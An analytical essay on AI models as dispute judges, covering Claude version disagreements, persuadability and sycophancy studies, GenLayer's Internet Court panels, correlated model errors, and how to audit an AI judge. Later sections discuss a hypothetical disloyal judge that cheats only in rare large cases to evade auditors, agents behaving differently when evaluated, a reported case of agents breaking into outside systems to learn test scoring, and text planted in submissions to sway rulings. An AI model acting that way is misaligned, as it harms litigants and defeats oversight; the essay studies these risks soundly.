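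This reasoning is odd, because a data breach would suggest that a thief made the payment, which would support the customer's story. The two versions seem to have disagreed more about who should pay when somebody uses a stolen card number than about what happened. Opus 4.7 was probably right if Lemon has to refund any payment the customer didn't authorise, and Opus 4.8 was probably right if the customer has to show that Lemon did something wrong. Neither this claim nor any of the other 98 has an agreed correct answer, and the human jurors' verdicts can't serve as one, since jurors make mistakes too.

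Ast and his co-authors think Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly and more consistently, and that the one change in a customer's favour followed the same logic. Their explanation is plausible, because a judge who demands more proof will rule against claimants more often even without a bias towards the company.

A stricter burden of proof explains only part of the change in the Lemon claims. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. In consumer cases, courts in many countries read an unclear term against the company that wrote it. For a customer in one of those countries, Opus 4.8 would have been applying the wrong rule, even if it did so consistently.

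Rerunning the 99 claims with an exact statement of what each side must prove, for example that Lemon must show that the customer authorised a disputed payment, could separate the two explanations. If the two versions then agreed, they had probably filled a gap in the rules differently originally. If Opus 4.8 still ruled for Lemon more often, bias would become more likely. Disputes in which the company makes the claim would be another good test, because a strict burden of proof should then help the customer.

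The authors also have a commercial interest, since Lemon was the first pilot customer for the service that Kleros sells to companies. The article recommends large, randomly chosen panels, which is close to what Kleros already offers. They therefore have a reason to stress how unreliable a single model is, but that doesn't account for ten changes out of eleven.

### How far a better argument sways the judge

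The Lemon experiment kept the submissions the same and changed the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis also varied the submissions. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, so that a competent lawyer could defend either result. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side.

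Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, ruled on randomly drawn pairs of these arguments. The two arguments in a pair always came from different advocates, and each advocate was equally likely to represent either side. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this:

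*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins, and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, *p* is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25. *p* is 0 if arguments never sway the judge and 0.5 if the judge always sides with the same advocate.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won about 58 to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. With the most persuadable judge, a party with the weakest advocate would have lost to one with the strongest about nine times out of ten, whichever side of the case it was on.

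Some of this is what a good judge should do, because the better advocate may have found a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis tested this by showing one of two copies of the same advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, then having the copies argue against each other. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, though mostly by a small margin, so legal content played some part. But the judges also responded to something that people didn't notice. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed with the judges that GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the judges did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, which shows how subjective the task is. Suttle and Lillis tested no human judges, so it remains unknown whether models are easier to sway than the people they would replace.

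A low persuadability score doesn't always reflect independent judgment. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable set-up, but it changed its ruling in 58% of contests when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It seems to have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its ruling in 11% of contests.

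Letting the loser appeal to the same model may not help much either. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided a case without hearing from either side and then read an argument for the opposite result. It changed sides in 11% of trials when the new prompt left out its first decision, but in 55% when the prompt included that decision and presented the argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. An appeal of this kind would reward people for complaining, even if the first ruling was right.

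Arguments probably matter less in a simple dispute over $60 than in an appeal that divided senior judges. But a company like Lemon repeatedly answers the same kinds of complaint, so it can refine its standard reply until the model responds well to it, whereas most customers write only one complaint. The company could also adapt its reply to the model judging the case, since Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models favoured the side that made more. Text planted in a party's submissions can also influence a model's ruling.

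### When the company writes the clause

Ast and his co-authors compare choosing a model to choosing an arbitrator. Companies in large commercial disputes put a lot of effort and money into that choice because they know arbitrators differ. The article suggests adapting arbitration's safeguards, so that the case record would identify the model and its version, institutions would keep lists of approved models, and a party could challenge a model with a known leaning. It also suggests having several models decide each case together.

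These safeguards work in commercial arbitration because both sides have lawyers and a say in who decides. A customer who opens an account with a crypto exchange has neither. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reviewed the dispute clauses of the ten largest exchanges and found that they usually require customers to take other steps before arbitration. The clauses also routinely exclude class claims, in which many customers bring a case together.

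Excluding class claims matters because the choice of model affects each customer very little. Suppose an exchange receives 10,000 claims of $60 each and its clause names ChatGPT 5.5 instead of Opus 4.7. At the rates in the Lemon experiment, about 1,100 more customers would lose, and the exchange would save roughly $67,000. Each of those customers would lose at most $60, so paying an expert to investigate the model wouldn't be worthwhile. The exchange can also test several models before it writes the clause, using past claims that customers don't have.

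Naming the model and version would at least let the customer know which model decided her case. She still wouldn't know how that version tends to rule, and the exchange would find it easier to rehearse its arguments. A named version may also become unavailable, which is why Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro for their later tests. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated juries, warns that differences between models may change when providers update their training data, safety policies or systems. If the clause lets the exchange pick the replacement, the exchange will have chosen both models.

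An approved list could exclude a model like GPT-5 nano. But ChatGPT 5.5 and both versions of Claude might well qualify, and the exchange could still pick the one that ruled for the customer three times in 99. The institution that keeps the list could prevent this by choosing a model at random after a dispute begins, which would also make rehearsal harder.

Any such institution would need a way to test the candidate models. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible source of test cases, a collection of 6,000 real online shopping disputes designed to reflect the decisions of crowdsourced juries. The paper argues that existing methods aren't good enough for such disputes, because the evidence is repetitive and each platform has its own flexible conventions. A model that agrees with these juries isn't necessarily right, but if it favoured buyers or sellers much more often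 than the juries did, that would be a good reason to look more closely.

The right to challenge a model is the hardest for a customer to use alone. The customer with the $60 charge could see that Opus 4.8 had ruled against her, but she would need to compare many claims to see that it ruled for Lemon more often than its predecessor had. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this. Stack & Story could count the arbitration results only because California law makes the American Arbitration Association and another provider, JAMS, disclose their consumer cases. If operators had a similar duty to publish results by model and version, consumer groups and regulators would have evidence on which to base a challenge. They would learn even more if operators had to run each new version on a fixed set of old claims before using it.

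A panel of different models, as in the Internet Court, can dilute one model's leaning but not a leaning that all its members share. Someone also still has to pick the members. If the exchange does, it can test whole panels on its old claims as easily as it can test single models.

The customers in the 99 claims had a more basic protection, since the jurors' rulings bound Lemon but not them. A customer who got an unfavourable judge could still take the claim to a court that Lemon hadn't chosen. It is doubtful that many would. Kleros cites a study by Lemon which found that 80% of users would rather stop using the app than bring a small claim against the company.

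## Internet Court: panels of models that decide disputes and release escrowed money

Internet Court is a standard for deals between AI agents, which are AI systems that negotiate, buy or pay on someone's behalf. It uses a panel of several models, rather than a single AI judge, to decide disputes. The GenLayer Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that helps govern the GenLayer blockchain, launched it with 26 companies on 10 July 2026. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) lists the crypto exchange OKX among those companies and the wallet provider MetaMask as a backer.

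Internet Court is closer to an arbitration service with an escrow attached than to a court. COIN360 could not identify any legal jurisdiction for it or any confirmed authority like that of a court. As with a Kleros vote, it is doubtful whether a national court would treat its rulings as arbitration awards.

In Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, Albert Castellana, who runs the company that builds the blockchain, says he wants to offer an alternative when a dispute over $10,000 doesn't justify hiring a lawyer. He doesn't claim to compete with the courts. A ruling might cost a few cents.

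### Claimed capacity and real disputes

Internet Court was in beta in July. Castellana told Forbes that the GenLayer network was handling about 350,000 transactions a day, including 20,000 to 25,000 decisions. These are the company's own figures. British Columbia's tribunal closed 6,928 disputes in a year, and GenLayer would pass that total every seven or eight hours, so most of its decisions can hardly concern the kind of dispute a court hears.

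Forbes describes one current user, Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for photos, videos and live reports. When somebody questions whether an image is genuine, Internet Court looks at its time and place, related posts and the user's earlier activity, and decides whether it seems authentic. This is closer to content moderation than to deciding who broke a contract. Castellana's figures don't show how many decisions settled a dispute between two AI agents, or how many released money from escrow.

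In March, four months before the launch, Heurist (2026), a catalogue of tools for AI agents, listed instructions for using Internet Court. The listing showed four installs, and the contracts ran on a test network, where the tokens have no value. This suggests far less use than 20,000 decisions a day, but one catalogue from before the launch is a poor measure of demand today.

The GenLayer team promises a public version later in 2026, when anyone could become a validator, and a token meant to attract more of them. TokenPost had earlier reported a plan to open the main network by the end of the year, apparently 2025, so the launch has already been delayed once.

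### The $1,000 website, bought by an agent

Suppose a buyer tells her agent to get a website with a working checkout page for up to $1,000, and a designer has an agent that takes orders for him. Internet Court links the existing protocols for such deals, rather than replacing them, so that the two agents can get from first contact to a final ruling.

The agents first identify themselves, for example through a blockchain standard called ERC-8004. This helps the buyer's agent know which agent it is dealing with, but it doesn't give the buyer the name of a person to sue.

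They then negotiate through A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and write a contract. In the March version on Heurist, a contract contained a statement for the panel to judge, guidelines for judging it and a definition of the evidence. The statement might be "The designer delivered a website with a working checkout page by 1 September." If the agents leave out the word "working", the designer may be entitled to payment for a page that crashes, and the buyer may never have read the contract. MetaMask's software lets an owner restrict what her agent can do. Such a restriction could keep the price under $1,000, but it wouldn't prevent a careless description.

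The buyer's agent pays the $1,000 into escrow, perhaps through x402, a payment protocol from the crypto company Coinbase. If both agents later agree on the outcome, the contract settles immediately. If the buyer's agent reports that the checkout page crashes but the designer's agent says it works, both submit evidence, and the case goes to a panel of models on GenLayer's blockchain.

The panel in the March version could answer only "party A", "party B" or "undetermined", so it could not order a $400 refund for a half-working site. Whoever writes the escrow contract has to decide beforehand what happens to the money after "undetermined", or the $1,000 could get stuck. The agents can also choose Kleros or UMA instead of GenLayer to decide the dispute, since the standard includes all three.

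Forbes describes a harder case for any panel. An agent orders a logo for a small clothes shop. The logo looks excellent, but a reverse image search suggests that it came from another designer's portfolio. If the shop owner runs that search a week after the two agents have approved the delivery, there is no money left in escrow to dispute.

### How five validators reach a ruling

The panel consists of validators, network participants who each run a language model. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* describes how the network picks five of them at random, or more if the contract's developer wants greater security, and makes one the leader. The leader uses its model to study the case and propose a ruling. The other validators check the ruling with their own models, and a majority is enough to accept it. According to Forbes Hrvatska, they vote without seeing each other's votes.

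Two models will rarely write the same ruling word for word, so the validators vote on whether the results are equivalent. The developer defines in advance what counts as equivalent. For the website dispute, a strict definition would require two rulings to name the same winner. A looser one might accept any ruling that reasonably follows from the evidence.

With the looser definition, the leader's preference could decide a close case, because the other validators might find either result reasonable. Two versions of Claude disagreed on 11 of the 99 Lemon claims, and the outcome of some of those claims could have depended on which version led the panel. The definition of equivalence may therefore matter as much to the buyer as the number of validators, but an agent that accepts a standard contract may not examine the definition.

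Anyone can appeal by paying a bond before the ruling becomes final. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes how new validators join the original ones and first decide whether the case should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a ruling, and the old and new validators vote on it together. Forbes puts the enlarged panel at 11. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator on the network has taken part.

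A unanimous mistake is hard to reverse because the original validators stay on the panel. If all five wrongly ruled for the designer and vote the same way again, the buyer needs the votes of all six new validators. If each new validator independently picks the right winner 80% of the time, her chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. After a mistaken 3–2 ruling, she needs only four of the six, and her chance is about 90%. An entirely new panel of 11 such validators would give her a chance of about 99% in both cases. GenLayer's more detailed page describes an enlarged panel, though GenLayer elsewhere calls it a "new, larger validator set", which suggests an entirely new one.

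### What validators lose money for

Validators deposit a stake, and the network can take part of it as a penalty. GenLayer lists two grounds for this, failing to process a transaction in time and failing to respond in time during an appeal, and doesn't include backing a wrong ruling.

Unlike a Kleros juror, a validator whose model is the only one to notice a crashing checkout page can vote for the buyer without risking his stake. But a validator who runs the cheapest model available doesn't risk his stake either, as long as he answers on time. TokenPost expects appeals to encourage better models, because validators want to earn as much as possible. That may work for rulings that somebody appeals, but it is less likely to work for a $1,000 dispute whose loser never looks at the result.

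A buyer who appeals gets a reward if the later panel agrees with her but may lose her bond if it doesn't. Someone also has to pay to run the extra models, and GenLayer warns that the network may not process an appeal without enough money for this. The buyer therefore has to pay up front to correct a mistake for which the validators may lose no money.

### Whether a human can stop the payment

In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor, who heads the foundation, says that AI handles the whole process. However, Forbes reports that an agent or a human can post a bond and appeal within 30 minutes of each ruling.

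This lets the buyer delay the payment but not stop it. Her appeal goes to more validators, and the procedure GenLayer describes has no step where a person can overrule them. If the ruling arrives at three in the morning, she will probably sleep through the appeal window. She could tell her agent to appeal whenever it loses, but then it would also spend her money on hopeless appeals. If she lets it choose when to appeal, she is relying on the same agent that may have written the bad contract.

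Riudor defends the short window by arguing that agents will disagree at machine speed and that the existing system suits people who can tolerate waiting. The launch coverage compares Internet Court with American civil disputes, which take 344 days on average. But the window could be much longer than 30 minutes and still be far shorter than that. Waiting two days for his $1,000 would hardly hurt the designer, and it would give the buyer time to open the website herself. Developers can build a longer delay or a pause into their own escrow contracts, as with any smart contract, but two agents trying to settle quickly are unlikely to ask for one.

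### Five judges and the jury theorem

GenLayer justifies its trust in panels with a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, each judge has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

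For five judges, the probability of a correct majority is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five judges are right. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the terms are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, which add up to about 94%. Eleven such judges would be right about 99% of the time, so an appeal would be well worth posting a bond.

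If the judges share all their errors, however, the panel is right 80% of the time whether it has five members or five hundred.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a panel less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than not. Suppose the designer submits convincing screenshots of a checkout page that no longer works, and each model rules correctly only 40% of the time. Even if the models err independently, a panel of five reaches the right result about 32% of the time and a panel of eleven only 25%, so the buyer would lower her chances by appealing to the larger panel.

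GenLayer describes the theorem as showing that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than any individual. This holds when all the judges are equally good, but a single judge who is right 95% of the time would be more reliable than a panel of five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Real models fall somewhere between complete independence and identical errors. The effective number of votes, or how many independent votes the panel is worth, is:

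*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Five judges count as five independent votes if *r* is 0, but as only one if *r* is 1.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven companies were. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

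The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy, although nobody would have known beforehand which model to pick. Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

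Changing the wording of the question barely affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it and left the panel with only 1.9 effective votes, which is a reason to doubt that longer reasoning makes a panel of AI judges more reliable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a somewhat better result with ten judges, created by running five small models with two different prompts each. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question. The judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.21, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

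The same study also tested three much stronger and newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of these comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models from one company did. Forbes gives Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples of the different models that GenLayer's validators use. On this evidence, using models from three companies gives little protection against shared mistakes.

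Hossain and colleagues found more variety by combining strong models with weak ones. Adding the five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. The researchers warn that the effective number of votes doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. A panel of independent but mediocre models can be less accurate than three good models that make the same mistakes.

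Neither study used real disputes, so the numbers for Internet Court may differ. Some of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a model whose answer differs from most people's on those pairs isn't clearly wrong. Errors might be less correlated in disputes with long files, where models could miss different documents, or more correlated if all the models are misled by the same screenshot. GenLayer could measure the correlation by running its validators on a few hundred old disputes with agreed answers, and publish the result.

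People make shared mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same material, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But the true gap may be smaller, because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and so hides any errors that particular people tend to share. Lindsay Lin of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly told Forbes that models often share training data and error patterns, whereas people are usually more independent. She still expects people to use AI for small disputes, because it will be cheaper and faster than human jurors.

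### What a larger appeal panel adds

The formula also shows that each appeal adds little. The table is based on the assumptions that the new validators' errors are as correlated as those in the studies, and that the panel grows from 5 to 11 and then to 23, doubling and adding one each time.

| Validators | Effective votes at Kohli's correlation (0.391) | At the correlation among small models in Hossain and colleagues (0.206) | At the correlation of GPT, Claude and Grok (0.56) |
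|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 23 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

At Kohli's correlation, the buyer's first appeal adds six validators but only about 0.3 effective votes. Even an appeal to every validator on the network would produce at most 2.6 effective votes. The cost of running the models rises with each added validator.

Shared errors also produce the rulings that are hardest to overturn. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong in only one case in 3,125. Models that share errors are unanimously wrong far more often. To reverse a unanimous ruling, the buyer must win over all six judges added on appeal, who are likely to share the mistake.

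Different evidence helps more here than additional votes. If five models have accepted the designer's screenshots, six more models looking at the same screenshots would help the buyer much less than one validator that opens the website and tries to buy something. *Internet Court aims to become the legal infrastructure for agentic commerce* (Cartagena, 2026) explains that GenLayer's contracts can draw on information from outside the blockchain, so such a test may be possible. But the contract has to require it, which again depends on how well the two agents wrote the contract.

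Panels still protect the parties against a single dishonest validator, and GenLayer is probably right that several models are harder to manipulate than one. But the jury theorem gives little reason to expect the eleventh vote to make a decision more accurate.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association presented its own standard for AI agents, the Legal Context Protocol, in June 2026. Forbes describes it as similar to Internet Court. The association is developing it with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company in Denver. Google, IBM and the crypto companies Circle and Ava Labs have contributed.

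The association has an advantage over GenLayer because it already has a roster of human arbitrators. If an agent's contract sent disputes to them, the buyer would get a named person who must disclose conflicts of interest and sign the award. How much that is worth depends on the procedure named in the contract. But even the association's AI arbitrator costs $2,500 per claim. To serve the buyer of a $1,000 website, the association would need a far cheaper procedure, and most of the saving would probably have to come from reducing the time a human spends on the case.

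### The draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, explains in more detail where people should be involved. Ben Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, published the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol as an individual draft through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. It has not been adopted as a standard. The current version dates from 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. The first version, published in April, was labelled "Standards Track", but the current one is labelled "Informational". Stone credits much of the design to a brainstorming session among nine AI agents, though he thanks ten by name.

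In Stone's design, an agent can raise a problem, but only its principal, the person or business it acts for, can start a dispute. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft with a similar name, lets agents file disputes themselves. Stone's first version covers only deals between businesses in the United States, so the website buyer in this example is a small American shop.

Its agent finds that the checkout page crashes and sends a flag to the owner. The flag costs almost nothing and is not binding. She has 72 hours to file a dispute and must deposit 10% of the price ($100), which she gets back if she wins. Software then draws AI arbitrators at random from a list, and they have four hours to rule. The loser pays them 2% of the price ($20). Either side can appeal within 12 hours for $150. Four of the five arbitrators on the appeal panel must agree, and their ruling is final.

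Above $1,000, human arbitrators decide, and the owner has 14 days to file. A shop buying a website for $1,000 could therefore get a human decision by agreeing to pay one dollar more. The human panel's fee would still be only about $100, which may be too little for anyone to read the file carefully.

The filing rule stops two badly designed agents from starting thousands of disputes against each other at their owners' expense, and it makes the owner look at the problem before she accuses anyone. But the design also treats silence as approval. If she is on holiday when her agent flags a fault in the website, the agent can't act for her. The flag expires after 72 hours, she loses the right to dispute the website, and the designer gets paid. A better rule might let a flag hold the payment for a week while the agent tries to reach her.

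She can also name someone in advance to file on her behalf. Stone suggests a part-time lawyer or a compliance team but doesn't require the delegate to be human. A business could name another AI agent and so remove the person from the process without formally breaking the rule.

Stone's own example shows how an AI panel might go wrong. A business asks its agent to book a hotel in Portland for $250 and doesn't name the state. The agent books a room in Portland, Maine, but the business wanted Portland, Oregon. The AI panel finds the agent's choice reasonable, but returns $175 to the business and leaves $75 for the seller. In Stone's account, the seller provided exactly the room the agent ordered, so it is hard to see why the seller should bear most of the loss. The business also forfeits half of its $25 filing fee, so it loses $87.50 in total.

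The draft is inconsistent about what happens when the arbitrators miss their deadline. In one place the buyer gets an automatic refund, but in another Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a different panel, because otherwise someone could win a case by disabling the arbitrators. The second rule is better, and a buyer and seller would need to know which one applies before trusting the escrow with $1,000.

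SwarmSync, Stone's company, would choose the arbitrators on the list. To prevent them from colluding, Stone suggests drawing them from different model providers and monitoring how often each pair rules the same way. The results for GPT, Claude and Grok suggest that using different providers won't do much to prevent shared errors. Monitoring is more promising, but two good arbitrators should also agree most of the time. To tell whether they agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, SwarmSync would have to test them on disputes with known answers.

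## A human against an AI before an AI judge: what could still be checked

Disputes with known answers are much harder to find when one party is an AI that is more capable than anyone who could check the ruling. The following case is invented, but all its arrangements resemble existing ones.

Suppose a programmer spends six months building a booking system for an AI agent that runs a chain of holiday flats. The agent has put her fee of $100,000 into escrow, and only the AI judge named in the contract can release it. The agent rejects the system because it loses bookings when many guests reserve at once. The programmer says the fault comes from a change the agent requested in the fourth month. Overnight, the agent files a 300-page technical analysis, parts of which she can't follow. She files eleven emails, and the judge rules for the agent.

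### Error, leaning and disloyalty

If the ruling is wrong, the cause could be an error, a bias or disloyalty. An error is a mistake that could have favored either side. For example, the judge might overlook the email in which the agent requested the change, but it could just as easily have overlooked one that hurt the human's case.

An AI judge can have a leaning, a steady tendency to favour one kind of party, without anyone intending it. For example, it might give more credit to long, polished reports, which AI agents produce more easily than people do.

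A disloyal judge rules for somebody else's benefit. It may do so because its developer also built the agent, because its operator (the company that runs it) earns much more from an agent with hundreds of disputes a year than from a programmer with one, or because the model favours other AI systems in general. It may understand the file perfectly and still write convincing reasons for the wrong result.

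| Check | Error | Leaning | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reasons with the file | Catches many mistakes | Rarely visible in one case | Catches only a careless judge |
| Rerunning the case with the order, wording or names changed | Catches unstable rulings | Catches a leaning tied to what changed | Misses a judge that recognises the test |
| Counting who wins over many cases | Says nothing about a single case | Works with enough cases and a fair baseline | Misses rare cheating |
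| A bond that a corrupt judge loses | Little effect | Little effect | Works if someone catches the judge and its owner minds the loss |

Comparing the reasons with the file can catch crude mistakes. In the experiment described in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, judge models occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other. The programmer could spot that without understanding the technical analysis.

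A judge would also make fewer errors if it ran the booking system itself. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews a study in which an AI judge followed coding agents step by step through 55 programming tasks. In one comparison, the judge differed from the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, while a model that saw only the finished work differed 31% of the time. That is a good reason to let the judge simulate a busy weekend of bookings, although nobody in the study was trying to mislead the AI judge.

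The next check is to rerun the case. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* sensibly requires, at minimum, that a judge's verdict not change with the order of the candidates, their identity, the wording of the prompt or the random seed. If the programmer wins only when the judge reads her emails first, the original ruling is worth very little.

But a judge can pass this test and still be consistently wrong. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did. On a question about the price of a permit, at least half of the models' answers were 50. On another, about the detention of immigrants, when a model's answer was paired with a person's, the model's was higher about 94% of the time. Arbel's earlier finding was more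 encouraging: models reproduced ordinary judgments of reasonableness. If the contract gives the programmer a "reasonable time" to repair faults, a hundred reruns might all produce the same number of days, and most people might still think it too short.

### How many cases it takes to find a tilt

The programmer's case can't reveal a leaning by itself, because a fair judge also rules against people. Somebody has to count many cases. If a fair judge would rule for the human half the time, the number of cases needed to find a tilt is about:

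*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

Here *d* is the tilt, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. The 1.96 means a fair judge fails the test one time in 20, and the 0.84 means the test detects a judge with this tilt four times out of five. If the judge rules for humans 45% of the time instead of 50%, *d* is 0.05 and the test needs about 780 cases. Detecting a ten-point tilt takes about 200 cases, and detecting a two-point tilt takes about 4,900.

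The harder requirement is knowing that half is the fair share of wins. People might win only 45% of their disputes with AI agents because they keep worse records. Or they might deserve to win 60%, in which case an even split would hide a serious bias against them. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem by assigning advocates to sides at random, but nobody can do that with the parties to a real dispute.

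An auditor could instead rerun old cases with the human's and the agent's names swapped, as one could test the American Arbitration Association's model by changing the companies' names. This test doesn't need a fair baseline, but it does require access to the judge and the old files, which the programmer doesn't have.

Counting wins is a poor way to catch a judge that favors AI agents only when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose the judge decides 10,000 disputes a year between people and agents, and ten of them involve $100,000 or more. It decides all the smaller disputes fairly, but humans win only four of the ten large ones when they should win five. The overall share of human wins falls from 50% to 49.99%, and detecting a bias that small would take 196 million cases.

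An auditor who looked only at the large disputes would need about 200 cases to detect a ten-point bias, and those would take 20 years to accumulate. During that time, the bias would make one person a year lose $100,000, and the operator would have replaced the model many times. The auditor would also have to guess that the size of the dispute was the trigger, when it could just as well be a particular customer or a phrase in the contract.

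Testing the judge on invented large cases would be faster, but it would work only if the judge treated them as real. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents often know when they are being evaluated and behave differently. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had broken into an outside company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. A capable judge might therefore learn what its auditors look for.

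### How large a bond would have to be

A bond is meant to deter the cheating that counting misses. Suppose that whoever controls the judge gains *g* from a corrupt ruling, and that somebody catches it with probability *q*. If nobody catches it, the cheat keeps *g*. Otherwise the cheat loses both the gain and the bond *B*. On average, cheating earns:

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qB*

This is zero or less, so that cheating doesn't pay, when:

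*B* ≥ *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If cheating would gain $100,000 and carries a 5% chance of getting caught, the bond must be at least $1.9 million, or 19 times the sum in dispute, to deter it. If the escrow has already paid and the cheat can keep the $100,000 even after getting caught, the bond must be $2 million. To stop an arbiter from stalling, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed a bond equal to the payment. A bond of that size would deter corruption only if the judge expected to be caught at least half the time.

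The bond would also cost honest judges money. Suppose that one honest ruling in 100 looks corrupt and makes the judge lose its bond. The bond would then have to be about $2.4 million to make honesty the better choice, and an honest judge would expect to lose almost $24,000 on each large case. The judge would have to recover this from its fees, so the programmer could pay nearly a quarter of her $100,000 for protection against corruption even when the judge is honest.

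The calculation also assumes that whoever loses the bond is the one who decides whether to cheat. A model owns nothing, so its operator would normally deposit the money, which gives the operator a reason to run the judge honestly. The bond is a much weaker deterrent if the model secretly favours its developer, because the operator loses the bond while the developer's agent collects the $100,000. To deter that, the developer would have to post a bond too.

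A bond in the model's own name would be even less reliable. Kolt lists possible sanctions for AI agents, such as confiscating their assets or switching them off, but doubts that the threat would necessarily deter them, because their motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. He contrasts sanctions with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people in a working legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct. An AI judge that treated rules this way would need no bond, but building one is an unsolved problem, and it is hard to tell from a judge's behaviour in tests whether it accepts the rules or follows them only while somebody is watching.

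The 5% is also a guess, since nobody can count the corrupt rulings that went unnoticed. A second AI assigned to catch them may run on the same underlying model as the judge and share its errors and biases. A human investigator would have to decide whether a ruling on a 300-page technical file was corrupt or merely mistaken. Even a good bond therefore depends on a trustworthy investigator, whom the programmer would have to trust instead of the judge.

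### Whether AI judges favour AI-written text

The best-known evidence that models prefer other models' work comes from choices between goods. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took human-written product advertisements, scientific abstracts and film summaries, and had five language models write their own versions. The models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of texts in both orders. Human research assistants also chose between the human-written texts and the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing which were which.

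| Type of text | Author of the AI version | Models chose the AI version | Humans chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products but slightly negative for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human comparison also used only 13 assistants, six for each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

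A published letter by Yu and others suggested that the models might simply have been responding to effective communication. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. It also argues that if AI text is more effective only with AI readers, that is the risk the team set out to study. The reply is fair in the programmer's case, because she loses if the judge gives the agent's report more weight than her emails, whatever the reason.

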